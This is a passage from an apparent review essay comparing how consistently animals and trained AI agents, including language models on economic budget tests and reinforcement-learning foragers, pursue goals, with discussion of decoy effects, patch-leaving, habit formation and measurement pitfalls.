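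The researchers clamped each worm by the middle at the border between two streams, leaving its head free to swing from one to the other. One stream carried bacteria on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried bacteria on which they grow a little more slowly. For 12 minutes, electrodes counted the throat contractions in each stream. Diluting a food raised its price, because the worm then needed more contractions to swallow the same number of cells:

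price = 1 / density

Each worm had to divide its contractions between the two streams, as a shopper divides a budget between goods. Worms generally preferred the better food, but they switched to the other once the better one was dilute enough. Across seven combinations of food concentrations, their average choices never violated the axiom.

This was an easy test, because worms choosing at random would have passed it 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore used the worms' responses to predict how they would do on a harder set of eleven budgets, which random choosers would pass only 6% of the time. They estimated that the worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing, but did not run the harder test. Each worm also faced only one combination of prices, so that it wouldn't fill up during the experiment. The results therefore show consistency in the worms' average choices, but not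 whether any individual worm would choose consistently across different prices.

A worm can satisfy the axiom by spending a larger share of its contractions on a food whenever that food becomes relatively cheaper. This simple rule prevents the mistake of the shopper described earlier, who contradicted herself by buying more apples when they were expensive. Katzen and colleagues prove that, with two foods, the rule prevents every violation of the axiom. To follow it, the worm only needs to bend its head further towards the side that smells better. The worms they studied contracted their throats at nearly the same rate in both foods and varied how long they kept their heads in each.

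Katzen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "rational". Technical rationality is consistent choice, which is all the axiom tests. Psychological rationality is choosing by sound reasoning, and biological rationality is choosing in a way that serves fitness. An agent can have any one of these without the others, and the worm's result is evidence only of technical rationality.

Worms also trade food against effort in an orderly way. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which are harder to swallow but equally nutritious. Worms slightly preferred the normal bacteria at equal densities, were indifferent when the filaments were one and a half times as dense, and preferred the filaments when they were twice as dense. A unit of hard food was therefore worth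 about two thirds of a unit of easy food, and this ratio correctly predicted indifference at two other pairs of densities. The mechanism was again simple, since the worms left patches of filaments more often.

### Mice and water dispensers

Mice have passed similar tests, in which each animal faced every set of options. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) housed groups of mice in a cage with four water dispensers. Each mouse carried a chip, so the same dispenser could give different mice different rewards. In one experiment the drops ranged from 6 to 22 microlitres, and in another the chance of getting a drop ranged from 20% to 80%. Each mouse made nearly 600 visits in a typical session.

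The researchers tested three principles. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a poor option C doesn't change how often the mouse chooses option A relative to option B. Regularity requires that adding C never increases A's share of visits. If A gets 60% of visits when B is the only alternative, and 70% once C is added, the mouse has violated both independence and regularity.

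Across the 15 mice in the main experiments, the researchers found no significant violation of any of the three. Regularity is the only one for which they report that this was also true of each mouse individually. The mice kept sampling the poor dispensers, even ones that gave nothing, so they were consistent in their tendencies but not in every choice. The task may also have been too easy a test, because the dispensers in each experiment differed in only one respect. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, violations in other species had appeared only when the options differed in at least two.

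### Third options that change the choice between two others

Animals seem to choose inconsistently when they have to trade off two qualities. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that adding a third option changed how strongly bees and jays preferred one of the original two to the other. They concluded that evolution hasn't made animals immune to psychological effects familiar from humans.

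*Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) reported the same kind of effect. Hummingbirds chose between a large flower with 45 microlitres of 30% sugar solution and a small one with 15 microlitres of 40% solution. The researchers then added a decoy with 10 microlitres of 35% solution. A decoy is an option that should attract few choices but might affect choices between the others. The birds liked the decoy least, yet its presence strengthened their preference for the large flower over the small one. Seven birds violated regularity, six of them by choosing the large flower more often in absolute terms.

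A worse flower nearby can change which flower a hummingbird chooses, which shouldn't happen if each flower had a fixed value for the bird. Many researchers therefore think that animals judge options by comparing them with whatever else is available. An observer who tried to infer such an animal's goal from its choices would get different answers depending on which options it had.

### Hungry starlings

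Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, proposed a more mundane explanation, that an animal's choices depend on how hungry it is. An experimenter can describe three options to a person, but a bird has to learn about them by eating from them. A new option therefore changes how much the bird has eaten, and a hungry bird may reasonably choose differently from a full one.

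They tested this on starlings with two main options and two decoys. A minute passed between one feeding opportunity and the next.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large main option | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick main option | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Quick decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

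Both decoys provide little food per second of delay, a ratio that strongly influences birds' preferences. But over a whole session, the large decoy provides four times as much food as the quick one, so starlings that trained with it would have been less hungry when they chose between the main options.

The researchers first gave the birds extra food instead of decoys, in amounts that matched what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the large main option more strongly when they had eaten less, so hunger alone could shift the preference.

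The researchers then tested the decoys themselves. They left the food intake of six birds alone, and these birds' preference for the large option again tended to be stronger with the quick decoy than with the large decoy (p = 0.06). Six other birds got extra food to cancel out the difference between the decoys, and their preferences showed no detectable change (p = 0.68).

With only six birds in each group, these figures are weak evidence that the groups really differed. A comparison within each treatment is more convincing. The same birds, equally well fed, chose between the two main options with and without the decoy, and the decoy made no significant difference. The researchers found apparent violations of regularity only when they compared trials from different treatments, in which the birds had eaten different amounts.

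Schuck-Paim and colleagues then reconsidered the earlier results. The hummingbirds' large flower yielded 92 joules per second, the small one 82 and the decoy 60. A bird that spent a fifth of its visits on the decoy would have gained energy more slowly, and greater hunger could have strengthened its preference for the richest flower.

In an experiment on jays, one group first chose between one raisin and three, while another chose between two options of one raisin each. Birds in the first group collected about 62 raisins each, and those in the second 25. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where a jay is presumably more exposed to danger. The birds that had collected fewer raisins chose the three raisins more often, as hungrier birds might.

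However, Nevai (2007) describes gray jays that became more willing to accept danger for food after researchers added to their hoards, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Nevai offers a model in which that response also makes sense. If having more food and having less food can both explain greater boldness, hunger can be made to fit either result, and only experiments that control it can show whether it applies. Schuck-Paim and colleagues make much the same point about the direction of such effects and don't claim that hunger accounts for every inconsistency. In another experiment with starlings, Bateson (2002) found no overall violations of transitivity or regularity, but adding a third option still strengthened the birds' preference for their favourite over the runner-up.

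### Food behind a wire lid

A decoy that an animal can smell but not eat should avoid much of the problem with hunger. Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, offered wild swamp wallabies two foods that they liked about equally, one richer in sugar and the other in nitrogen. In some trials, the researchers added a third food, better than both, under a wire mesh lid. It resembled the nitrogen-rich food but contained nearly three times as much nitrogen.

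Wallabies that had chosen the similar food when there was no decoy were more likely to switch when the decoy was present than those that had chosen the sugary food (p = 0.044). Across the whole group, the change in choices was not significant (p = 0.284). The researchers also treated each feeding site as one individual, which is only roughly right, and the wallabies had been able to eat the decoy food on the two previous days. This evidence for a decoy effect is suggestive but not strong.

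When all three foods were available, the wallabies chose the best one first in only 8 of 32 visits, even though they had preferred it in every paired test before and after the main experiment. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three options were too many to process in a bush full of other smells. Hunger is unlikely to explain the result, since it would have to make a wallaby less interested in the most nutritious food only when both other foods were present.

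Groups can also look more consistent than their members. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, let 12 monkeys choose between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less-liked item added. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger option. But when they liked the added item very little and the next trial came after 10 seconds, eight of the 12 had no significant preference. With 30 seconds between trials, that number fell to five. Time may explain part of the result, since a monkey still chewing the less-liked item is not ready to take its favourite food in the next trial.

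### Paying for useless news

Pigeons make a far more harmful mistake. In experiments by the psychologist Thomas Zentall and colleagues, one option gave food 20% of the time and immediately showed a colour that revealed whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time but gave no such signal. The birds preferred the first option, even though they couldn't act on the information. A bird that always chooses it gets 60% less food than it could have.

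Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found the same preference in starlings, which chose the informative option 99.9% of the time. They went on choosing it almost exclusively when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10%, and so lost 80% of the available rewards. They reversed their preference only when the chance reached zero. When they could choose between the colours directly, they ranked them correctly by the chance of food, so they had not misunderstood what the colours meant.

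The proposed explanation is that in the wild such information is useful. A predator that sees its prey vanish down a hole gives up and looks for something else. Suppose that finding a prey takes time s, chasing it takes t, eating it takes h, and the chance of catching it is p. A predator that always completes the chase gains food at the rate

R = p / (s + t + p·h)

while one that learns immediately whether the chase is hopeless, and abandons it if so, gains

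R = p / (s + p·(t + h))

In the laboratory, the birds had to wait the full 10 seconds even after a signal that no food was coming. If they don't count that wait or the time between trials, the informative option seems to give one reward for every 10 seconds of waiting, and the other option one for every 20. The informative option then looks better however low its chance of food.

This account predicts that the preference will disappear if the information comes too late to save any time. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on a group of starlings that saw the informative colour only at the end of the 10 seconds. These birds almost always chose the 50% option, which is strong evidence that the timing of the information drives the preference.

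The explanation also requires the birds to ignore search time, which is harder to defend as good foraging. The first experiment had 25 seconds between trials. If that time is counted and the bird can abandon hopeless waits, the informative option would give 0.44 rewards a minute and the other 0.86. So the starlings' choice would have been a mistake even if they could have acted on the information. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that wild foragers mostly meet prey one at a time. In that case, ranking prey by gain per second of chase is sensible, whatever the search time. The birds may therefore be applying a rule that works for single encounters to a choice between two options.

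### Staying too long in a patch

Foragers also have to decide when to leave a food patch that is running out. Under the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, an animal gains food fastest if it leaves when its rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate it can achieve across the whole habitat, including travel time.

Suppose a bird feeds on bushes that each yield 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and flying between bushes takes two minutes. If it leaves each bush after three minutes, it gets 24 berries every five minutes, or 4.8 a minute. A fourth minute would yield only four berries, which is below that average, so it should leave. If it strips every bush, it gets 30 berries every seven minutes, or about 4.3 a minute.

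Foraging animals usually respond to the factors in the marginal value theorem, which predicts when they should leave a patch of food. Worms, for example, leave a patch of bacteria sooner when it is depleted or hard to eat. But the biologist Peter Nonacs surveyed 26 studies in 2001 and found that foragers fairly consistently stayed longer than the theorem predicts. He attributed this to the fact that the theorem includes only the rate of gain. When he simulated animals that also took account of their hunger, predators and chances to reproduce, they too stayed longer than predicted.

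This can't be the whole explanation, because Gary Kane and colleagues reported in 2019 that laboratory rats with no predators to avoid also overstayed. A tendency to undervalue delayed rewards could explain both this and the rats' impatience in a separate task. If so, overstaying is partly a real failure to get as much food as possible, though a very consistent one.

Ecologists often study these decisions by counting the food an animal leaves behind. A forager should quit when

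H = C + P + MOC

where H is its current rate of harvest, C is the energy it spends, P is the cost of exposure to predators, and MOC is the "missed opportunity cost", the value of what it could be doing elsewhere. The animal can only estimate that last term from what it sees and smells.

Parker, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, manipulated the estimate in wild mice. Mice in nine outdoor enclosures searched for seeds in trays of sand, some under plants and some in the open. The researchers fixed steel shakers of peanut butter, oats and honey beside some trays, whose contents the mice could smell but not reach. Mice foraged longer in the exposed trays when these decoys were nearby. In a separate field experiment, traps with a decoy just outside the entrance also caught more mice.

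Parker and colleagues argue that the smell is useful information about how good a place is, so the response need not be irrational. This is plausible, but the result gives it only modest support, because they had allowed for either result beforehand, since the smell could also have been a sign that better food was available elsewhere.

### Does the animal still want the food?

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing the food, or it may just have acquired a reflex that food once reinforced. Its ordinary behaviour looks the same either way. The outcome-devaluation test, which the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced in 1981, distinguishes the two.

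The experimenter first trains the rat to press a lever for, say, sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and gets an injection that makes it sick, until it refuses them. Finally it returns to the lever, which must now deliver no pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something nasty. If the rat pressed in order to get pellets, it should now press less than a rat that never learned to dislike them. If the lever simply triggers pressing, the rat should press as much as before.

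Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less once the food became unattractive, so they were pressing for the sake of the food. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After the pellets became unattractive, the rats with less training pressed less, but the others kept pressing at about the usual rate. Long training seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

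If this holds generally, more reinforcement can make an agent *less* goal-directed, at least in a task that never changes. But it doesn't hold for every task, even in rats. In 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats that could choose between two actions, each earning a different food, stayed sensitive to devaluation after extended training. A rat that has to keep choosing between foods has a reason to keep track of which action produces which food.

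The evidence in people is much weaker. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that, after eating their fill of a snack, people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks on one day pressed less for it, while people who had practised on three days did not. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits by longer training, two of which tried to repeat Tricomi's experiment. A preregistered study by four laboratories also found no overall effect of the amount of training in 2022.

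People may have habits that stay hidden whenever they have time to think, so these failures don't show that people have none. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people to press a particular key for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys. People who had practised for days made the old response when they had to answer very quickly, but answered correctly with slightly more time. The usual devaluation test gives people plenty of time, so it may measure their ability to override habits more than whether they have any.

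### What animals are consistent about

The devaluation experiments also show how immediate an animal's goals are. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they weren't hungry, then deprived them of food. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that particular food while hungry and so learned how good it was in that state. The rats acted on the value they had learned for that food, rather than pursuing whatever would best meet their bodies' needs.

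The worms' goal is less clear, because they fed from both streams. To maximise their intake of the better food, they would have fed only from the stream that contained it. To maximise their total intake, they would have fed only from the denser stream. Maximising growth would have led to almost the same choices as maximising total intake, because worms grow nearly as fast on one food as on the other (0.43 compared with 0.50 per day). Katzen and colleagues suggest that the worms may value variety, may be checking for something better on the other side, or may just be unable to stop their heads swinging. They conclude that the worm is probably not maximising fitness, at least in how it feeds.

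So a simple animal can choose consistently even when an observer cannot tell what its choices are for. Animals are fairly consistent about nearby goals such as food and water when the options are few, their hunger is constant and the task resembles one their ancestors faced. Some of the reported failures disappear under those conditions, though the wallabies' confusion and the rats' overstaying suggest that others are real. Fitness matters only indirectly, because pursuing these goals usually helped the animals' ancestors survive and breed. Where that connection fails, consistent choices can work against fitness, as when the starlings gave up four fifths of their food in almost every choice they made.

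## Comparing trained agents with organisms

Few researchers have scored trained agents and living things on the same scale, and their results disagree. Scientists who ranked both using their own judgement considered machine-learning models less coherent than animals. In tests, some language models have made more consistent choices than people. Reinforcement-learning agents forage much as animals do in one kind of task, but do far worse than children in another. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests rather than between the agents.

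### Fourteen scientists and sixty entities

The broadest comparison is Sohl-Dickstein's informal 2023 survey of 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five scientists, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis or ranked the entities by both qualities, which reduced the risk that raters would produce the relationship they expected.

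Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, those ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. At the same judged intelligence, models ranked far below living creatures on coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, since extra intelligence persists in a lineage only if organisms use it to increase their fitness.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The wording of the coherence question may partly explain the disagreement. Raters had to judge how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess. Raters who weighted these parts differently would have ranked the entities differently.

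Simple behaviour also tends to look coherent. A sea anemone does so little that an observer will rarely see it undermine itself. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that crows may be just as coherent, and that people may understand fewer of their actions. If coherence means being easy to describe, an oak is more coherent than a rat. Yet the rat is the better example of an agent pursuing a goal, because it can learn to press a lever for water when it is thirsty.

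The list of institutions has a different problem, because people list the ones they have heard of. In a hypothetical set of 400 organisations, with 100 for each combination of clever or dull and coherent or muddled, cleverness and coherence are unrelated. But if the dull, muddled ones never become well known, they will be missing from the list. It will contain 200 clever organisations, half of them coherent, and 100 dull ones, all coherent, so cleverness will seem to go with muddle.

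This doesn't explain the gap between models and animals, but rankings across groups are hard to interpret anyway. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human because organisations consist of humans. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study and its results suggestive. Even "suggestive" may overstate what the results show about trained agents and organisms, because the survey recorded a few scientists' opinions of the models of early 2023, not how those models behaved.

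### Budgets for people and language models

The economists' test of consistent choice, which Andrews recommends for language models, scores people and models on the same index. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets. Each budget was 100 points to spend on two goods at randomly chosen prices. Depending on the set, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model completed each set 100 times, and 347 Americans did versions of the same tasks.

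The table gives average scores on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions. The last two columns give the scores when the researchers either reworded the prices or replaced free choice with a list of 11 options.

| Kind of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
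| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four cases. This was very unlikely to be luck, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves. But a shopper who always spends 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, will never contradict herself. Like the worm's habit of leaning towards whichever food smells better, this simple rule lets her choose consistently without weighing outcomes.

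The rewording changed "1 point buys so many units" to "1 unit costs so many points" without changing the budgets. GPT-3.5's consistency fell in every case, and when it divided money between itself and a stranger, it tended to buy relatively more of whatever became more expensive. Rewording also made people less consistent in some tasks, but the model's consistency fell further. Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" or "all or nothing". This can't be the whole explanation, because splitting the points evenly at every price would have earned a perfect consistency score.

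Later models were less fragile in at least one respect. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both, and a list of options no longer made a significant difference. People have averaged between 0.86 and 0.98 in comparable experiments. Small versions of Llama and Qwen scored between 0.95 and 0.99, but dropped as low as 0.74 when they were given all 25 budgets in a single prompt. The main experiments varied the format of the questions and answers but not the wording of the prices, the change that had caused GPT-3.5's largest fall.

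These scores measure consistency within one conversation. When Wang and colleagues told the models to act as a woman, an old person or a mathematician, for example, their consistency didn't change significantly. But in a separate set of games about sharing and risk, such roles changed the models' choices in about 36% of comparisons. A model can therefore follow one set of preferences consistently in one conversation and a different set in the next. The models could also see all their earlier answers, whereas people usually have to remember theirs. The money and tomatoes offered to the models were imaginary, whereas Rivalan and colleagues' mice drank real water.

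Some language models divide budgets between two goods more consistently than people do. This is the clearest result in favour of trained agents, but it covers only their choices in a questionnaire and does not show whether they pursue anything for long.

### When to leave a patch

Animals often stay in a patch of food longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) found and explained the same behaviour in trained agents.

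Their simulated world was a flat square, 32 metres across, with two patches. An agent inside a patch received a reward that shrank by about 1% with each step, while the patch grew darker to match. As soon as the agent entered the other patch, the one it had left returned to full value. The researchers trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each, with the patches at varying distances.

On average, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps. They stayed nearly ten steps longer for every extra metre between patches, which fits the theorem's prediction that a forager should stay longer when travel takes more time. But they stayed about 16 steps longer than the theorem's optimum. In the theorem, later food is worth as much as immediate food, whereas the agents' training algorithm discounted later rewards.

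The earlier invented bird shows why discounting makes a forager stay longer. Its bushes yield 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries in successive minutes, flying between them takes two minutes, and the best policy is to leave after three minutes. Now suppose that the bird values a berry a minute from now at only 80% of a berry today, and that each minute's berries count from the start of that minute. Arriving at a fresh bush is then worth about 30.2 berries to it, including all future bushes. After three minutes, its options are worth

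leave now: 0.8² × 30.2 = 19.3

stay one more minute: 4 + 0.8³ × 30.2 = 19.5

It should therefore stay a fourth minute. What looks like a mistake by one standard is the best choice by another.

When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the best leaving times using each agent's own discount rate, the average overstay fell from 16 steps to 0.9, which they could not distinguish from zero. They mention that people and monkeys in similar computer tasks also overstay less once researchers account for discounting or attitudes to risk. Yet human mushroom pickers in the wild seem to leave at about the right time even without these adjustments.

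The agents also partly resembled monkeys internally. In monkeys, activity in one brain region rises during a visit to a patch, and rises faster before an early departure. Parts of a trained network showed the same pattern. When the next patch is further away, a monkey's brain activity rises more slowly and has to rise by more before the animal leaves. In the network, only the size of the rise changed significantly. Similar behaviour can therefore come from mechanisms that differ in detail.

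Other trained agents do much worse at a similar task. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) gave three algorithms patches with the same shrinking rewards in a two-dimensional world. DreamerV2, which learns to predict what will happen next, tended to stay in patches only slightly too long. PPO, which learns by trial and error without a predictive model, stayed far too long. It stayed longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. The third, R2D2, showed no sign of learning the task.

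Fonseca and colleagues go too far in crediting DreamerV2's success entirely to its predictive model, since the agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained foraged well without one. Those agents had 80 times as much training, and Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any of their algorithms to the task. Their result does show that the same reward can produce very different behaviour in different algorithms, so a comparison of trained agents with animals depends on which agents one picks.

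### Children in the animals' arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from a 2019 competition. Animal-AI is a simulated arena with tasks that mostly come from research on animals, such as finding food behind a barrier or using a block as a tool. Children and programs had to collect coloured "fruit" before time ran out while avoiding hazards. Most of the programs used reinforcement learning. Their developers knew which objects would appear but had never seen the tasks.

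Across 40 tasks, the children earned on average 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The two groups were about equal at finding food in the open and choosing between visible rewards, but the children were much better at the other tasks. Changing only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling significantly changed how well the programs did on a simple task. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the programs relied on shortcuts learned in training instead of a general ability to find food.

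The conditions weren't equal. The children had twice as long for each task because they needed time to react. The programs could not drop out, but only 59 of the 107 children who provided some data finished all 40 tasks, and those who did may have been unusually keen.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) compares trained agents with a hand-written program that steers towards visible rewards and turns at random when it gets stuck. This program would have come 27th out of 64 in the competition. Dreamer-v3, a newer relative of DreamerV2, would have come 25th after 25 million steps of training that included versions of all the test tasks. PPO would have come 61st, one place behind a program that moved at random. However, a customised version of PPO had won the competition after 70 million steps of training designed for it. A few fixed rules can thus beat a poorly trained agent, so a score in the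 arena does not measure goal-directedness.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the arena on the same 40 tasks. The models succeeded at some of the easiest tasks but did worse than the children throughout. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The controls also made the tasks harder. A model wrote a short script, such as a command to turn 180 degrees, and saw only one picture after the script had run, so it could turn past the food without seeing it.

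Psychologists have underrated animals in a similar way. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the example of dogs. Some experimental designs initially obscured their ability to keep track of hidden objects, but later experiments with several independent measures suggest that they have it. An agent in the arena may likewise score low because it struggles with the controls, sees poorly or reasons weakly, even if it is pursuing the fruit.

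### The hawk that the observer can't see

Wispinski and colleagues could explain their agents' overstaying because they had set the rewards and discount rates themselves. Researchers studying rats have to estimate the discount rate from behaviour, often the same kind of behaviour that they want to explain.

Animals also have many needs at once. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese unless a hawk is near, and a hawk is near in 20% of trials. An observer who can't see the hawk records a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. On the maximum entropy measure, it scores

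0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ = 0.19

An observer who can see the hawk includes it in the causal model and proposes a different goal, which is to eat when it is safe and stay away when it isn't. That goal predicts every move, so the score is

ln 1 − ln ½ = 0.69

The mouse has done exactly the same things in both cases. On the capability-adjusted measure, its score likewise rises from 0.6 to 1.

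The difference can change which of two agents seems more goal-directed. A robot that goes to the cheese in 95% of trials, and that hawks don't threaten, scores 0.49. The first observer will call the robot more goal-directed than the mouse, and the second will call it less goal-directed. If hawks were near in half of all trials, the first observer would score the mouse 0, even though it never made a mistake.

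Hunger was a similar hidden variable in the starling experiments. The problem is smaller for an agent such as the patch forager, which has no predators and never gets hungry. Language models are more like the mouse, because their training may leave them with several aims, such as finishing a task and keeping answers short.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that when an animal departs from a model of what it maximises, researchers can use the departure to improve the model. This is reasonable when the revised model makes a new prediction that could fail, as theirs did when they delayed the signal about food. Without such a test, a hidden need can explain any behaviour. If hawks are supposed to explain why the mouse doesn't always go to the cheese, the obvious test is to keep hawks away and see whether it then goes every time.

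### Laboratories and habitats

Researchers usually test a trained agent in its training environment or a very similar one. For example, the distances in the patch foragers' tests fell within the range used in training. Laboratory animals, by contrast, are rarely tested in an environment much like the one where their ancestors lived.

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) argue that this difference can make sensible animals look irrational. Natural conditions vary from place to place and are autocorrelated, meaning that conditions at one time tend to resemble those shortly before. Animals should have evolved rules that exploit these patterns. In an experiment without the patterns, the same rules can produce circular preferences or contrast effects, in which an animal's response to an option depends on what it had before.

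An invented example shows how a contrast effect might make sense. Two birds can each feed for one of the next two hours, and must hide for the other. Feeding now yields 4 berries. Feeding later yields 10 if conditions turn good and 2 if they don't. One bird has lived through weeks of scarcity and puts the chance of a good hour at 10%. The other has just come from a long run of good hours and puts it at 50%. For the two birds, waiting is worth

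after scarcity: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 berries

after plenty: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 berries

The first bird should feed now and the second should wait. If an experimenter fixes the yield at 4 berries an hour, the second bird seems to reject good food because of its past, and its choice looks like a bias.

The biologist John McNamara, one of Fawcett's co-authors, makes the same argument about several supposed irrationalities. He thinks some decision rules make evolutionary sense only if the environment that shaped them varied in particular ways. D'Onofrio and colleagues also stress that natural selection doesn't follow principles of coherence, so a choice that seems odd by economic standards may still improve an animal's fitness.

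In one evolutionary simulation, greater ability caused apparently irrational behaviour. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) evolved artificial animals that had to predict the next item in a repeating sequence of two symbols. Animals with enough neural capacity learned the pattern, while the rest always guessed the more common symbol. When both kinds were then given a sequence with no repeating pattern, the simpler animals kept guessing the more common symbol. The more capable ones guessed each symbol in proportion to its frequency and did worse.

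If one of two symbols comes up 70% of the time, always choosing that symbol gives the right answer 70% of the time. Choosing it 70% of the time and the other symbol 30% of the time gives the right answer in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). People often make this mistake too. The habit of looking for patterns is valuable in a world full of them, but it does harm in a test that has none.

This argument can't account for every failure in animals. The wallabies whose choices seemed to shift because of a decoy were in the wild. Some rules that were once sensible may also be harmful now. Parker and colleagues mention animals that use light to guide feeding or reproduction and make mistakes under artificial lighting at night.

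Trained agents also go wrong outside their usual environment, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin was moved. A comparison is unfair if it tests the agent in familiar conditions and the animal in unfamiliar ones. Testing both in familiar conditions would show how consistent they can be, and testing both in new conditions would show how much of that consistency remains.

### Rivals

The reward in the patch-foraging task depended only on what the agent did. An animal's fitness also depends on its rivals, so the best behaviour can change even when the food and the weather stay the same. For example, a male fiddler crab's fitness depends on the size of other males' claws.

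More intense competition can favour less careful decisions. *The Janus face of Darwinian competition* describes simulated agents that could look at several samples before deciding. Under indirect competition, they evolved to take repeated samples and to adjust their sampling to how variable the environment was, but under extreme competition they evolved to decide immediately after a single sample. An observer who tested both populations without rivals might call the second impulsive, although each strategy was the best one for the conditions in which it evolved.

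Stronger selection can therefore produce agents that look less deliberate. Researchers can remove this difference from a comparison with organisms by training agents against each other, because each agent's best policy then also depends on what its rivals have learned.

### Experience and the place of learning

A patch-foraging agent was trained for 120 million steps, or roughly 33,000 episodes of the length Wispinski and colleagues used. A starling in an experiment learns about its options in far fewer trials. But the starling starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for finding food, while the agent's network had to learn to see, move and forage from scratch.

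More practice improves performance, but long training also seemed to turn some rats' lever-pressing into a habit. If heavy training has a similar effect on networks, an agent could look more consistent in a familiar task while responding less to whether the result is still worth having.

It's also unclear which biological process training corresponds to. *The roots of rationality* distinguishes adaptation within an individual, through thinking, learning and development, from changes in populations through markets, culture and genetic evolution. Reinforcement learning resembles learning within a lifetime because it adjusts one agent based on that agent's own results. But it also resembles evolution, because it often starts from a network with no useful behaviour and has to build the abilities that an animal inherits.

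Language models are even harder to compare with organisms. Their pre-training passes on material from human culture, later training rewards them for particular behaviour, and they can adapt within a conversation without any change to their parameters. Someone could reasonably compare a finished model with a newborn animal, an experienced adult or a species.

The choice affects how researchers run their tests. Mecattaf and colleagues couldn't afford to keep all 40 tasks in a single conversation, so each language model started every task without any record of the earlier ones. The models were compared with children in the arena, who could learn from one task to the next.

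### Separating selection from environment

Animals differ from trained agents both in the process that shaped them and in the environment where that process took place. A direct comparison can't show which difference matters, so the table separates the two.

| | Simulated or text-based environment | Natural environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolution, or an algorithm modelled on it** | Digital creatures; language models trained by evolution strategies | Worms, starlings and people |
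| **Reinforcement learning** | Patch-foraging agents; CoinRun players; language models trained with rewards | No clean case, because wild animals learn from rewards with brains that evolved |

Most comparisons so far have been between opposite corners of the table. Comparisons within the left-hand column are more informative because the selection process differs while the kind of environment stays the same.

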